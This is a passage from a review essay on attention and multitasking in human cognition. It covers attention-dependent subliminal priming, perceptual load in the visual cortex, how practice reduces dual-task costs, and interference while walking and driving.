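- In the first, the target came either at a fixed moment or at one of several moments. On otherwise identical trials, priming was 19 milliseconds when people could predict the moment and absent when they could not.
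- In the second, a green square announced a third of the targets about 600 milliseconds in advance. Priming was 13.5 milliseconds with the square and 0.7 without it.
- In the third, the word "early" or "late" told people when to expect the target, and was correct 80 per cent of the time. For early targets, priming was 14.4 milliseconds after the correct word and an unreliable 2.5 after the wrong one.

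None of the 36 participants reported seeing a prime, and they judged the primes no better than chance.

People also responded more slowly when they were not expecting the target, so the prime's influence might have faded before they responded. To check this, Naccache and colleagues compared the slower responses from the attended trials with the faster ones from the unattended trials. Priming was still 16.4 milliseconds in the slower attended trials and an unreliable 3.8 milliseconds in the faster unattended trials, so fading cannot be the whole explanation.

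These results are good evidence that unseen processing can depend on attention. However, the participants had only one task, so nothing was competing with the prime for a channel. Naccache and colleagues suggest that people open a window of attention for a few hundred milliseconds around the time they expect the target, and a prime that falls within this window benefits. Pichon, Guex and Vuilleumier (2016) found in *Influence of Temporal Expectations on Response Priming by Subliminal Faces* that attention in time also influences priming by unseen faces.

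Attention to a location seems to matter less consistently. *The Role of Spatial Attention in Nonconscious Processing* reports that unseen faces engaged cognitive processes wherever people were attending, and concludes that the need for attention varies with the type of information. *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing* did not find that spatial attention changed priming from unseen numbers. But participants took 800 to 850 milliseconds to respond, compared with about 500 in similar studies, so there may have been little priming left for attention to change.

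### Kiefer's account

In *Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing*, Kiefer, Adams and Zovko (2012) propose a general mechanism for such effects. Signals from the prefrontal cortex raise the gain of neurons in pathways relevant to the current task, so that a given input is more likely to make them fire, and lower the gain in other pathways. People make these adjustments before a stimulus arrives, so the adjustments can affect how they process stimuli they never see. However, an unseen stimulus cannot prompt a deliberate change of strategy. Workspace units strengthen or weaken inputs in a similar way in the 1998 simulation by Dehaene and colleagues.

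The account explains why the same unseen stimulus can affect people in one task but not in another. In experiments that Kiefer and colleagues review, unseen shapes primed responses when people judged the target's shape but not when they judged its colour. Unseen numbers primed responses only when they fell within the range of the visible targets. For example, an unseen 2 primed responses when the targets were 1 and 4, but not when they were 3 and 4.

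Kiefer and colleagues also hold that processing of unseen stimuli depends on limited attentional resources. Martens and Kiefer (2009), in *Specifying attentional top-down influences on subsequent unconscious semantic processing*, found less priming between related words after a hard task than after an easy one. People had already responded to the first task when the prime appeared, so the task's effect must have outlasted the response. Slowness in redirecting attention explains this more easily than signals from the two tasks competing for the same fibres, although some processing of the first task could have continued after the response.

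Banks (2021), in *Mechanisms of Unconscious Thought*, describes attention as a gradient with two thresholds. The brain does not process a stimulus below the lower threshold, and the person becomes conscious of it above the higher one. Between them, processing is unconscious but still receives some attention. To use invented numbers, suppose the thresholds are 5 and 10 and a prime has a strength of 4. If attention multiplies that strength by 1.5, the prime reaches 6 and affects the response without becoming conscious. If a second task reduces the multiplier to 1.1, the prime reaches only 4.4 and has no effect. A prime with a strength of 6 would stay between the thresholds in both cases. On this account, load could abolish one priming effect and spare another without any competition for a communication channel.

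### Load in the visual cortex

According to Nilli Lavie's perceptual load theory, perception has a limited capacity, and whatever the main task leaves unused goes to processing irrelevant stimuli. People therefore process distractors during an easy visual task but not during a hard one. *Blinded by the load*, a 2014 review, cites evidence that load can weaken the brain's response to irrelevant stimuli within the first 100 milliseconds, and as early in the visual pathway as the primary visual cortex (V1) and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals to V1.

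Bahrami, Lavie and Rees (2007), in *Attentional Load Modulates Responses of Human Primary Visual Cortex to Invisible Stimuli*, asked whether this also happens when people cannot see the irrelevant stimuli. Seven people watched blue and white letters at the centre of a screen, looking for a T of either colour in the easy condition and for a blue Z or a white N in the hard one. While they did this, the researchers showed one eye faint drawings of tools in two of the four corners, and hid them, like Ophir's circle, by showing changing patterns to the other eye. After each 20-second block, people guessed which pair of corners had contained the drawings, and did no better than chance.

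The response to the drawings in V1 was smaller when the letter task was hard. The response to the changing patterns alone did not reliably differ between the hard and easy tasks, so the reduction was not a general drop in activity in these parts of the cortex. The next two visual areas, V2 and V3, showed similar but unreliable reductions. This evidence is suggestive and needs a larger replication, because the study had seven participants and only four or five small units of brain volume per corner in each area. Bahrami and colleagues measured only the brain's response, so their study doesn't show whether the reduction affects what people do.

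Torralbo, Kelley and colleagues (2016), in *Attention induced neural response trade-off in retinotopic cortex under load*, found a pattern that looks more like the division of a fixed supply. As people searched among more items, the response to the items in V2 and V3 rose, and the response to irrelevant checkerboards fell at the same rate. The checkerboards were visible, however. In both studies, the main task and the irrelevant stimuli were also both visual, so they may have competed within vision. A non-visual task, such as arguing on the phone while driving, would not necessarily have the same effect on what a person sees.

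Duncan and colleagues provide better evidence of interference between senses. In their first experiment, 24 people identified the pitch of a tone and then reported which side of a small square had a gap. The square appeared 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after the tone, and a mask replaced it within 200 milliseconds. People reported the gap less accurately when the square came sooner after the tone. Because the mask cut off the visual input, a simple delay in choosing the second response could not easily explain these errors. Accuracy still fell at short intervals in later experiments that removed the need to switch senses, tasks and hands.

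They attribute the errors to weaker perception or to trouble storing the square in visual short-term memory. An earlier brain-wave study by Brisson and Jolicoeur supports an effect on perception, at least in some tasks. A harder tone task weakened early visual responses when people had to distinguish four possible stimuli, but had little effect on those responses when people only had to detect a target. People had to report the stimuli in these experiments, so the results show that a conscious task can disturb early perception, but not that it disturbs processing that remains unconscious.

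### Priming during a second task

To test that, Fischer, Kiesel and colleagues added a tone task to the number task described above (*Selective impairment of masked priming in dual-task performance*). The targets were always 1, 4, 6 or 9. Some primes came from the same set, so people had practised responding to them as targets. The other, novel primes (2, 3, 7 and 8) were never targets, so people had no practised response to them and any effect they had probably depended on their meaning.

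In the first experiment, 32 people responded to the tone and then to a number that followed 70, 170 or 800 milliseconds later. They responded to the number 334 milliseconds more slowly at the shortest interval than at the longest. Even so, practised primes produced 12 milliseconds of priming, excluding trials that repeated the same digit, and this effect did not vary reliably with the interval. Novel primes produced 4 milliseconds of priming, which was not reliable. When the number came first and people gave it priority, practised primes produced 17 milliseconds and novel primes 5. When people did only one task per trial, both kinds of prime produced 12 milliseconds.

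There is only weak evidence that processing the meaning of an unseen number requires attention while a practised response does not. The difference between the two kinds of prime was not statistically significant in either dual-task experiment, and it fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07) when Fischer and colleagues combined the experiments.

The experiment with the number first is more informative about the cause. The prime appeared 100 milliseconds before the number, and on some trials the tone came 800 milliseconds after the number. The brain could not have been processing the tone when it received the prime, but novel primes still had no reliable effect. If the second task was responsible, it probably interfered because participants had to keep two sets of rules ready, not because they were processing the tone.

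Mao, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Essential Role of Executive Attention in Unconscious Visuomotor Priming*, increased the load on memory instead. Between judgments of shapes, people compared a new item with the one they had seen one, two or three steps earlier, which meant constantly updating what they remembered. In one experiment, with 28 people in the analysis, they had to remember the position of a black rectangle in a grid. In the other, with 29, they had to remember digits. Unseen shapes produced these priming effects, in milliseconds:

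| Items to remember | One step back | Two steps back | Three steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 32 | 12 | 3 |
| Positions | 8 | 13 | 21 |

The fall with digits was statistically reliable, but the rise with positions was not. If interference depended only on overlap between the tasks, remembering positions should have done more harm than remembering digits, because positions and shapes are both visual. Mao and colleagues suggest that remembering positions also sensitised the visual pathways, in line with Kiefer's account, and that this offset the interference from the load. They also admit that the position task may have changed how people traded speed for accuracy. The sensitisation explanation is plausible but tentative until it is tested directly.

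Other experiments found no harm from load. Perea, Marcet and colleagues (2018), in *Is masked priming modulated by memory load?*, asked people to decide whether strings of letters were words. Seeing the same word as a masked prime helped them about equally under high and low memory load. Fischer and colleagues cite a similar result by Bodner and Stalinski, whose participants rehearsed eight digits. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment by De Loof and others in which a greater verbal memory load even increased priming between related words.

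Mao and colleagues try to reconcile these results by distinguishing keeping information in memory from manipulating it. They propose that only manipulation uses the executive attention that unseen processing needs. *Unconscious priming shares a common resource pool with the manipulation subsystem*, from the same research group, tested this distinction and found that priming fell only when people had to manipulate what they remembered. The distinction is consistent with most of the memory studies but less so with Fischer's first two experiments, in which practised primes kept their effect even though people had to coordinate two tasks.

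The group's 2025 paper, *Athletes demonstrate an advantage in unconscious processing under working-memory load* (Mao, Huang and colleagues), extended this work to 56 elite table tennis players and 56 people without sports training. Under load, the players showed more priming than the non-athletes when the unseen stimuli were balls marked with the point of contact, but not when they were simple shapes. A higher load still reduced the players' priming with both kinds of stimuli. Long experience may therefore strengthen an unseen signal without making it independent of attention.

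### Whether the primes were really unseen

If people can partly see the primes when a task is easy, a harder task may reduce priming by reducing their awareness of the primes. The result would then be weak evidence about unconscious processing. This is a real risk, since Banks cites evidence that load raises the threshold for awareness of a stimulus.

Fischer's participants identified the primes slightly better than chance, with *d′* values of 0.22, 0.37 and 0.48 in the three experiments. For someone with no bias towards either answer, these correspond to about 54, 57 and 59 per cent correct. Novel primes had a reliable effect only in the third experiment, where visibility was highest. But people detected novel primes about as well in the second, so visibility probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Mao and colleagues' 2022 experiments are stronger in this respect, because people could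 not reliably identify the primes even under the lightest load.

Another problem is that excluding people who seem to have seen the primes may make the remaining group look less aware than it is. In the study of athletes, the researchers discarded anyone who reported seeing the primes or who identified them significantly better than chance in 100 trials. Someone who can identify 56 per cent of primes would usually be kept, because 100 trials are too few to distinguish 56 per cent from guessing. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, published in January 2026, argues for looking at dissociations instead of selecting data this way. If priming increases across conditions while people become worse at identifying the prime, a little leftover awareness cannot easily explain both changes.

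Asking about the prime on every trial, rather than testing visibility afterwards, creates a dual task, as Wendt and Hesselmann point out in *Unconscious processing*. The check itself therefore adds the kind of load whose effects researchers want to measure. The consequences are hard to predict. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing*, from January 2025, describes experiments with large shapes made of smaller ones. With a single task, the large shapes produced priming in one experiment, but this disappeared when people also had to report on the primes. For the small shapes, there was moderate evidence of priming only when people had the extra tasks.

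### Less amplification, a shared channel or disrupted timing

When load does reduce priming, it may do so for at least three reasons. The conscious task may draw away the attention that amplifies weak signals. It may occupy a channel also used to process the unseen stimulus. Or it may disrupt timing, either because people can no longer prepare for when the prime appears or because they respond so late that its influence has faded.

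Amplification has the best support so far. Naccache and colleagues abolished priming without a second task, and restored it with a cue that carried no information about the number. They also showed that late responses could not fully explain the result, although they did vary how well people could prepare for the right moment. Timing and amplification are closely linked here, because people amplify signals that arrive when they expect them.

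Late responses are also unlikely to explain all of the losses under memory load. In the 2022 experiments by Mao and colleagues, responses to the shapes slowed as the load increased, whether participants were remembering digits or positions, but priming fell only with digits. They consider a shared network of frontal regions and weaker activity in V1 as possible explanations for that fall, but their response times cannot distinguish between the two.

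An experimenter could separate the explanations by varying the load while always telling people when the prime will appear. If this restored priming, the load had probably disrupted preparation. If priming remained weak, strengthening the prime while keeping it invisible would test whether it had lacked amplification. A shared channel would be more likely if the loss of priming depended on how much information the two tasks sent at the same moment, and if unseen primes also slowed the conscious task. Fischer and colleagues found that primes in the number task affected responses to the tone, but this could be crosstalk between responses because both tasks used left and right fingers.

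There is also some evidence that unseen information follows a more separate route than seen information. *Conscious awareness changes how the brain processes conflicting information* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes experiments in which Zheng and others showed people a colour word before a coloured target. They compared the effects of the actual word and the word people believed they had seen. These effects were independent when the word was invisible but interacted when people saw it, as one would expect if the two kinds of information met only in a workspace. However, the word had no significant effect on response times when it was fully suppressed, so the experiments could hardly have detected an interaction in that case.

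### Learning a sequence without noticing it

In implicit learning, people can see every stimulus but may not notice the pattern that connects them. In a sequence-learning task, for example, a light appears in one of several positions and people press the matching key. The positions follow a repeating order that people are not told about. If they become faster and then slow down when the order changes, they have learned something about the original order, even if they cannot describe it. Researchers add a second task, such as counting tones, to test whether this learning needs attention.

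Researchers disagree about whether a second task blocks learning or only its expression. People who are busy with tones may learn the sequence but be unable to use it to respond faster. To find out, an experimenter can train people with the tones and then test them without. If the advantage for the repeating order appears at once, they learned the sequence despite the tones. If it is still missing, the tones probably interfered with learning. The comparison also has to allow for conscious knowledge, because people with only one task are more likely to notice the sequence and deliberately predict the next light.

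Even a real loss of learning would not show that conscious and non-conscious processes share a channel. The tones may make the gaps between lights irregular, or people may pause to update their count. Either could make successive positions harder to associate. An experimenter could test this by adding similar pauses without any tones. A loss only with the tones would be better evidence for competition, though the tones might still have interfered by drawing attention away from the lights.

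When people cannot see the stimuli either, attention may be needed for learning itself. Mao and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Mastropasqua and Turatto concluded that attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning, where people learn from the outcomes of their responses to cues they do not see. The study concerned attention to a location, so, like Naccache's experiments, it supports a need for amplification more directly than it supports competition with a second task.

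## Whether practice takes a task off the shared channel

A learner driver often stops talking at a junction where an experienced driver keeps talking. Practice could produce this difference in at least three ways. Driving may come to bypass the bottleneck, so that signals from the eyes reach the hands and feet by a separate route. It may still pass through the bottleneck but spend much less time there. Or driving and talking may use some of the same representations at first and different ones later.

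A separate route for the practised task would support the view that automatic tasks have their own channels. Faster passage through the same channel would support a shared channel, since the practised task would still need it. Representations that no longer overlap would support the view that tasks interfere only where they use the same parts. The dual-task cost is the extra time or errors from doing two tasks together instead of separately. All three changes would reduce it, so a reduction alone doesn't show which one occurred.

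### Reading stories while taking dictation

Spelke, Hirst and Neisser (1976), in *Skills of divided attention*, trained two students, Diane and John, to do two language tasks at once. In 29 one-hour sessions over six weeks, the students silently read short stories while writing down dictated words, which came at about ten a minute. At first their reading speed and comprehension dropped badly. Hirst, Spelke and colleagues (1980), in *Dividing attention without alternation or automaticity*, report that after six weeks both had returned to the students' normal levels for reading alone.

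By then the writing looked automatic. The students copied the words accurately but did not notice when the words were related in meaning. In later sessions they practised writing each word's category instead of the word itself, which they could not do without understanding the word. Hirst and Neisser describe two further studies. In the second, people copied whole dictated sentences as they read. Hirst and colleagues argue that neither rapid alternation between the tasks nor automaticity explains this skill.

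The group's reply to its critics, *Limited capacity theories and the notion of automaticity*, adds that researchers cannot assume a central processing mechanism exists. It also rejects the common suggestion that such a mechanism is the seat of awareness, on the grounds that only introspection could confirm this.

That is a reasonable challenge, but reading speed is too coarse a measure to rule out a bottleneck. Suppose each dictated word delayed reading by 150 milliseconds. At ten words a minute, Diane and John would have lost 1.5 seconds per minute, or 2.5 per cent of their reading time. Ordinary variation between stories could easily hide a loss that small.

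### Two quick responses at once

Schumacher and colleagues looked for such delays in 2001. *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* (2025) describes how they simultaneously presented a visual stimulus that required a button press and a sound that required a spoken response, and gave the two tasks equal priority. After fairly modest practice, at least some participants responded as quickly and accurately to both as to either one alone. The remaining interference depended on instructions about priorities and on whether people preferred to do the tasks together or one after the other, as Meyer and Kieras's account of strategic waiting would predict.

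These results show that people can learn to avoid the usual cost, at least when the tasks use different senses and different kinds of response. They do not show that the bottleneck has gone, because a short central stage may cause no measurable delay. In the stage model, suppose a person needs 100 milliseconds to perceive a picture and 150 to perceive a sound. Both appear at once, and the picture reaches the central stage first. The sound's wait then depends on how long the picture occupies that stage:

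| Central stage for the picture | The picture leaves it at | The sound waits |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 300 ms | 150 ms |
| 100 ms | 200 ms | 50 ms |
| 50 ms | 150 ms | 0 ms |

In the last row, only one task at a time can use the central stage, as before practice. The sound task arrives there just as the picture task leaves. Perception times vary, so the two tasks would sometimes need the stage at the same time. If the 50-millisecond gap between their arrivals had a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, the sound task would still wait only about 10 milliseconds on average.

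An experimenter could expose this bottleneck by starting the sound 50 milliseconds before the picture. Both would then reach the central stage together, and if the picture were processed first, processing of the sound would be delayed by 50 milliseconds. Adding a third task should also help, because it leaves fewer gaps in which the central stage is free. The 2025 study found that people still performed worse when doing three tasks at once, even after practicing with two. However, a third task also creates more chances for overlap and a new combination to coordinate, so a bottleneck may not be the cause.

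### Pairing a practised task with a new one

A stronger test is to put the practised task second, after an unfamiliar one. In the earlier example with an SOA of 50 milliseconds, the second task waited 150 milliseconds for the first to leave the central stage. A practised second task that still needs that stage would wait just as long, even if practice had cut its time there to 20 milliseconds or less. If it no longer needs the stage, it would not wait.

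The same reasoning applies to a driver who is arguing. If practice has only made driving decisions faster, each one delays the driver's replies very little, but braking may still have to wait while the driver chooses a reply. Only a separate route for driving would prevent delays in both tasks. Researchers who measured only the conversation could find almost no delay and wrongly conclude that driving no longer used the shared channel.

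Some people do seem to really bypass the shared channel. Ruthruff, Van Selst and two colleagues reported in 2006 that some of their participants carried out two tasks in parallel, while others did not. A group's average delay may therefore not match the delay of anyone in it. If half of a group had no delay and the other half had a delay of 100 milliseconds, the average of 50 would look like a modest speed-up in everyone.

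Practice may also help people schedule two tasks better without changing how they do either one. Szameitat and Ball cite evidence that practising two tasks together, but not separately, trains skills such as switching, and that these skills carry over to modified versions of the tasks. Diane and John practised their two tasks together, so part of their improvement could have come from better coordination.

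### Faster processing in the frontal lobe

Brain imaging can help distinguish the three outcomes because each should produce a different pattern of brain activity. Dux, Tombu and colleagues (2009), in *Training improves multitasking performance by increasing the speed of information processing*, compared them in people who practised two tasks over two weeks. In one task, participants pressed a button that matched a face, and in the other they gave a spoken response that matched a sound. By the second week, the extra time needed to do both had fallen to about a tenth of what it was in the first session.

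The researchers looked for parts of the prefrontal cortex that were more active during two tasks than during one and that became less active as people improved. This led them to the inferior frontal junction, a small region towards the back of the frontal lobe. They then tested each explanation there:

- If practice had moved the tasks to another route, communication between this region and others should have changed. The researchers found no such change, and activity in sensory and motor areas did not increase.
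- If the tasks had come to use separate groups of neurons, a computer should have become better at telling from the region's activity which task a person was doing. It became worse.
- If the region had become faster, its response should have come earlier and ended sooner. Early in training, its activity peaked about 500 milliseconds later when people did two tasks than when they did one. By the end, this difference had disappeared.

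Dux and colleagues concluded that the tasks still passed through the prefrontal cortex, but in quick succession. Their best evidence is the change in timing. The fall in activity is less informative, because they had used it to choose which region to study.

The evidence against the other two explanations consists mostly of null results. In Buchen (2009), *How brain training makes multitasking easier*, the psychologist Russ Poldrack warns against putting too much faith in them and notes that other methods of analysis might have given different answers. Such brain scans measure blood flow instead of the signals between neurons, so they could miss a small direct route.

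Buss, Wifall and colleagues (2014) simulated the experiment in *Integrating the Behavioral and Neural Dynamics of Response Selection* to look for a possible source of the speed-up. In their model, the units that direct attention to each task suppress one another, so only one task at a time gets extra activation from attention. Each time the model links a stimulus to a response, it leaves a trace that brings that combination closer to its threshold, so the combination reaches the threshold sooner the next time.

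The simulation reproduced both the faster responses and the changes in brain activity. When Buss and colleagues confined learning to one part of the model, the cost of doing two tasks at once fell less than it did in people. They infer that the improvement is spread across control, sensory and motor systems, a possibility Dux and colleagues had allowed for. The simulation also shows that a dual-task cost can disappear while the tasks still compete for attention, but it can't show that this happens in human brains.

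### Representations that grow apart

Six years later, a larger study, *Training conquers multitasking costs by dividing task representations in the frontoparietal-subcortical system* (Garner and Dux, 2015), found evidence for the explanation that Dux and colleagues had rejected. The researchers scanned 100 people before and after training. Participants pressed buttons to report which of two shapes had appeared, which of two sounds had played, or both at once. One group practised these tasks over several days, separately and together. The other practised a visual search task, so that both groups spent time training.

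A computer analysis measured how distinct the activity patterns for the two tasks were in a network of frontal, parietal and deeper brain regions. In the group that practised the shapes and sounds, people whose patterns became more distinct improved more at doing the tasks together. This relationship did not appear in the control group, so it probably was not a general effect of training or of repeating the scan. According to the University of Queensland's (2015) account of the study, separating the brain's responses to the tasks reduces their competition for neural resources.

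The 2009 and 2015 studies may conflict partly because they used different tasks. In the 2009 study, one task required the hand and the other the voice, whereas both tasks in the 2015 study required button presses. Two tasks that use the hands probably overlap more before training, so training has more overlap to reduce. The 2015 study also related brain changes to differences between individuals, and a large sample makes such relationships easier to detect.

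Two tasks could produce more distinct patterns and still share some neurons, because each voxel in a scan covers a great many of them. The result is also a correlation. Separation may have caused the improvement, or people who learned the tasks better for some other reason may also have produced more distinct patterns.

A reanalysis of the same experiment, *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity* (Garner, Garrido and Dux, 2020), links the improvement to changes in the connection between the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, and the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare actions. If that is right, at least part of the limit lies in how these two areas exchange information. Training could relieve it by improving the exchange, even if neither area changed much internally.

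The separation that helps people do two tasks together may make the training less useful for learning a third, as one would expect if shared representations help people to generalise. In *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap*, researchers trained 178 people on a multitasking exercise, some of them while a weak current passed through the scalp above the prefrontal cortex. A current of one milliampere made the training more useful for a different task, visual search. Among people who received it on the left side, changes in how much brain activity for the trained tasks overlapped predicted the gains in search.

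### Thirty thousand cars

None of these imaging studies gave people nearly as much practice as a commuter has at driving. *Extensive experience remodels neural task circuitry to increase automaticity of categorization* (Cox, Scholl and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Participants used a phone app to sort computer-blended pictures of cars into two arbitrary categories. The researchers scanned them after about four hours of practice and again after roughly 16 more. By the second scan, each participant had sorted more than 30,000 pictures over five to ten weeks.

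The researchers looked for where the brain distinguished the categories by using the fact that neurons respond less to a stimulus when it resembles the one before. If a region responds less to the second of two cars in the same category, but not when two equally similar cars are in different categories, it represents the category as well as the shape. After four hours of training, visual regions towards the back of the brain distinguished shapes, while the prefrontal cortex distinguished categories. After the longer training, the visual regions distinguished categories too, and their activity had become less closely linked to activity in the prefrontal cortex and more closely linked to activity in motor areas.

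Lehigh University's *The Brain's Shortcut to Mastering New Skills* reports that the category signal also appeared less than 200 milliseconds after the picture. In Dehaene's masking experiment, the widespread rise in activity that accompanied conscious sight of a digit began later, at about 270 milliseconds. Participants could therefore have begun to sort a car before they were conscious of it, although the timing does not prove that their response relied on the early signal.

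At both stages, participants also sorted cars while watching for coloured discs at the edge of the screen. They got better at doing both at once, and those with the largest drop in the link between visual and prefrontal regions improved most. During the long training they only sorted cars, so practice in coordinating the two tasks probably explains little of this improvement.

In Georgetown University's *Georgetown Researchers Show How Brain Rewires Itself To Enable True Multitasking* (2026), the senior researcher, Maximilian Riesenhuber, says that the circuitry changes "so the brain can do two things at once." The finding is the most direct evidence so far that practice can move a task onto another route, but it comes from only 11 people (ScienceAlert, *Your brain really can learn to multitask and scientists just revealed how*, 2026). With a sample that small, an observed correlation of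 0.7 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. Watching for discs may also demand less of the prefrontal cortex than an argument does.

### How the results fit together

Differences in the amount of practice could reconcile much of this evidence. Dux and colleagues found no new route after two weeks of practice, and Cox and colleagues found that sorting still engaged the prefrontal cortex after four hours. The slower route through the prefrontal cortex may gradually train the direct one. Each time the prefrontal cortex links a sight to a response, visual and motor neurons are active close together in time, which could strengthen the connections between them. Dehaene and colleagues used a similar rule in their 1998 simulation. People might then process a task faster within days but develop a direct route only after weeks or months.

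But dual-task interference almost disappeared in Dux's participants without any sign of a new route. If this result is right, people don't need a new route to perform two simple tasks together. A new route would also protect a practiced task from interference by a slow, unfamiliar one, but neither Dux's experiment nor Garner's tested this.

For training that lasts days or a couple of weeks, separation of representations has the best support, because the evidence for it includes the largest sample, a trained control group and a link to individual improvement. Faster processing is compatible with it, since two tasks that interfere less should each finish sooner. The car experiment makes a separate route more plausible for skills practised for years, as driving is for most people, but a larger study needs to repeat the result.

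Even if it were confirmed that the practised task bypasses the prefrontal cortex, its signals would still have to travel from the temporal lobe to the motor cortex, so they might use some of the same long-range fibres as an argument does.

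## Walking, driving and typing while thinking of something else

If practice moves tasks off a shared channel, the change should show most clearly in heavily practiced skills like walking, driving and typing. Someone who walks 5,000 steps a day takes about 30,000 steps in six days, roughly the number of car pictures that Cox and colleagues' participants sorted. People should be able to use these skills while thinking about something else, without harming the skill or the thinking, so researchers have to measure both.

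### Walking and counting

In the usual experiment on walking, people walk alone and then walk while doing a mental task, such as subtracting threes from a number. The cost to walking is a percentage:

cost = (walking alone − walking with the task) / walking alone × 100.

A person who slows from 1.4 to 1.26 metres per second has a cost of 10 per cent.

Al-Yahya, Dawes and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive motor interference while walking*, pooled experiments of this kind and found the clearest effect in walking speed. Tasks done in the head, such as mental arithmetic, seemed to disturb walking more than tasks that involve reacting to outside signals. Someone waiting for a tone has nothing to do between tones, whereas someone subtracting has to keep a number in mind and update it constantly.

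A slower walk is hard to interpret, because people may slow down on purpose to be safe. Irregular steps are better evidence of interference, since few people would choose them. *Locomotor-cognitive dual-tasking is reduced in older adults relative to younger* (Mustafovska, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) combined 39 studies of 2,561 people, comparing adults with an average age of 71 to adults with an average age of 26. It found that age made the most difference to measures of irregularity. Across all measures of walking, adding a mental task worsened the older group's performance by about 7 percentage points more than the younger group's. For variability in speed, the difference was 33 points.

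The age difference in how much walking worsened also depended on the mental task. It was 19 points with arithmetic and 17 with texting, but the groups did not reliably differ when they counted backwards or recited alternate letters of the alphabet. Texting also needs the eyes and hands, so some of its effect on walking may come from local overlap.

Performance on the mental tasks also fell, by about 8 points more in the older group, although only 11 of the 39 studies contributed to this figure. The review is less precise than its size suggests, because Mustafovska and colleagues lacked the data to calculate how much each outcome varied and instead weighted the results by sample size. They also rated only 13 of the 39 studies as having a low risk of bias.

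Mustafovska and colleagues cite evidence that controlling movement depends more on executive functions as people age. Older people have had the most practice at walking, so practice alone cannot keep a skill automatic. A task that once ran without the shared channel may come to need it again, perhaps because weaker senses and muscles make each step less predictable.

In young adults, the effect of a mental task on walking can be too small to detect. *Neural Correlates of Dual-Task Walking* reports that a second movement task made their steps slower, shorter and more variable, while a mental task had no such effect. Both tasks changed activity in frontal and central parts of the brain. The mental task might have changed this activity even in someone sitting down, so the recordings don't show that walking needed the same regions. The difference in gait is consistent with interference from local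 overlap between tasks, since walking and the second movement both needed motor control.

### Phone calls and brake lights

David Strayer and his colleagues have studied phone conversations in a driving simulator. In two of their experiments, drivers talked on the phone about topics they had picked from a list while following a car that braked from time to time. The researchers found that drivers who were talking responded more slowly and were less likely to notice unexpected events.

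A conversation is hard to time, so these experiments cannot show exactly what the driver was doing when the brake lights came on. In *Central interference in driving* (2006), Jonathan Levy, Harold Pashler and Erwin Boer replaced the conversation with a much simpler task. Their 40 participants had to brake as soon as the car ahead showed its brake lights. Occasionally, they also heard one or two tones or saw one or two flashes, and reported the number aloud or by pressing a key on the steering wheel.

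According to the press release *'Hands free' isn't mind free* (2006), people braked 174 milliseconds later when the two tasks coincided than when they came 350 milliseconds apart. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 16 feet during that delay. This is the psychological refractory period, in a task that most adults have practised for years. The delay was just as long with tones and spoken answers as with flashes and key presses, so an overlap in senses or movements cannot explain it. The timing of the brake lights had little effect on the counting task, so nearly all of the slowing was in braking.

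Levy and colleagues concluded that even simple, well-practised responses pass through the central bottleneck. This conclusion depends on whether braking at brake lights is really automatic.

### Which parts of driving need control

In *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*, Engström, Markkula and Victor (2017) propose the cognitive control hypothesis that mental load harms only the parts of driving that depend on deliberate control. Automatic parts should be unaffected, and their review found that they sometimes even improve.

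The hypothesis relies on Shiffrin and Schneider's distinction between consistent and varied mapping. On real roads, drivers often see brake lights without needing to brake, so the mapping is inconsistent however many years they have driven. An instruction to brake immediately every time the lights come on is also new to them. But drivers nearly always have to brake when something ahead looms, meaning that its image grows rapidly as they approach, so this mapping is consistent. Because the hypothesis defines automaticity by the history of the mapping, a researcher can predict, before adding cognitive load, which responses will suffer.

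*Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses* (Engström, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) describes several experiments that fit this pattern. In two of them, mental load reduced the benefit of a warning. In a study by Muttart and others, the car ahead braked with its brake lights switched off, and load affected drivers' braking only when an earlier event had warned them. Baumann and others hid an obstacle round a bend. Load slowed drivers who had seen a warning sign, but not those who had to react to the obstacle without one.

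The size of an object's image grows at a rate of

*Wv* / (*d*² + *W*²/4) radians per second,

where *W* is the object's width, *d* its distance and *v* the speed at which the driver is closing on it. For a car 1.8 metres wide and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, this is about 0.2 degrees per second at 50 metres and 5 degrees per second at 10 metres. A driver who relies on looming therefore gets little information until the gap is short.

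This could explain why studies of phone calls and similar tasks have reported such different delays. Engström compared braking with and without load in ten experimental conditions, including some of Strayer's. If *H* is the time gap between the two cars in seconds, the average response times in milliseconds were approximately

without load: 445*H* + 286
with load: 882*H* − 112.

| Gap between the cars | Without load | With load | Delay |
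|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 731 ms | 770 ms | 39 ms |
| 2 seconds | 1,176 ms | 1,652 ms | 476 ms |
| 3 seconds | 1,621 ms | 2,534 ms | 913 ms |

In Engström and colleagues' computer model, a driver brakes when evidence builds up to a threshold. Looming contributes strongly and brake lights only weakly, but control can boost the response to the lights. In an example with invented numbers, the threshold is 1, the lights contribute 0.2 per second and control adds 0.8, so an undistracted driver brakes after one second. If a conversation has taken up control, the lights alone would take five seconds to reach the threshold, so looming usually triggers braking first. When the gap to the car ahead is short, looming comes soon and the conversation makes little difference.

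The model explains the pattern well, but the modellers assumed that a second task removes control from braking completely. Drivers' choices might also explain part of the pattern, including some of the 913 milliseconds, because drivers with a long gap have time to finish a sentence before they brake. The gaps are partly estimates, because several of the original papers did not report them fully.

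The looming results are better evidence for an automatic response than for a separate channel. Looming captures attention, so an approaching car may interrupt the conversation and immediately win the competition for the workspace's broadcast slot. The driver would then brake without delay. An experimenter could test this by measuring whether drivers stumble over their words when something looms, and by repeating Levy's experiment with looming in place of brake lights.

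### Why load can steady the steering

Many experiments have found that drivers keep a steadier position in their lane when they have something else to think about. Overloading a shared channel should instead make them worse at staying in their lane, and using separate channels should leave their steering unchanged.

*Hierarchical Control and Driving* (Ward, Cooper and Strayer, 2013) tested whether this depends on how predictable the road is. Twenty-seven people drove in a simulator on a straight motorway at a fixed speed. They drove with no other task, while repeating each number they heard, or while repeating the number from two steps earlier, which is much harder. The simulated wind was absent, moderate with one pattern of gusts, or moderate with three overlapping patterns.

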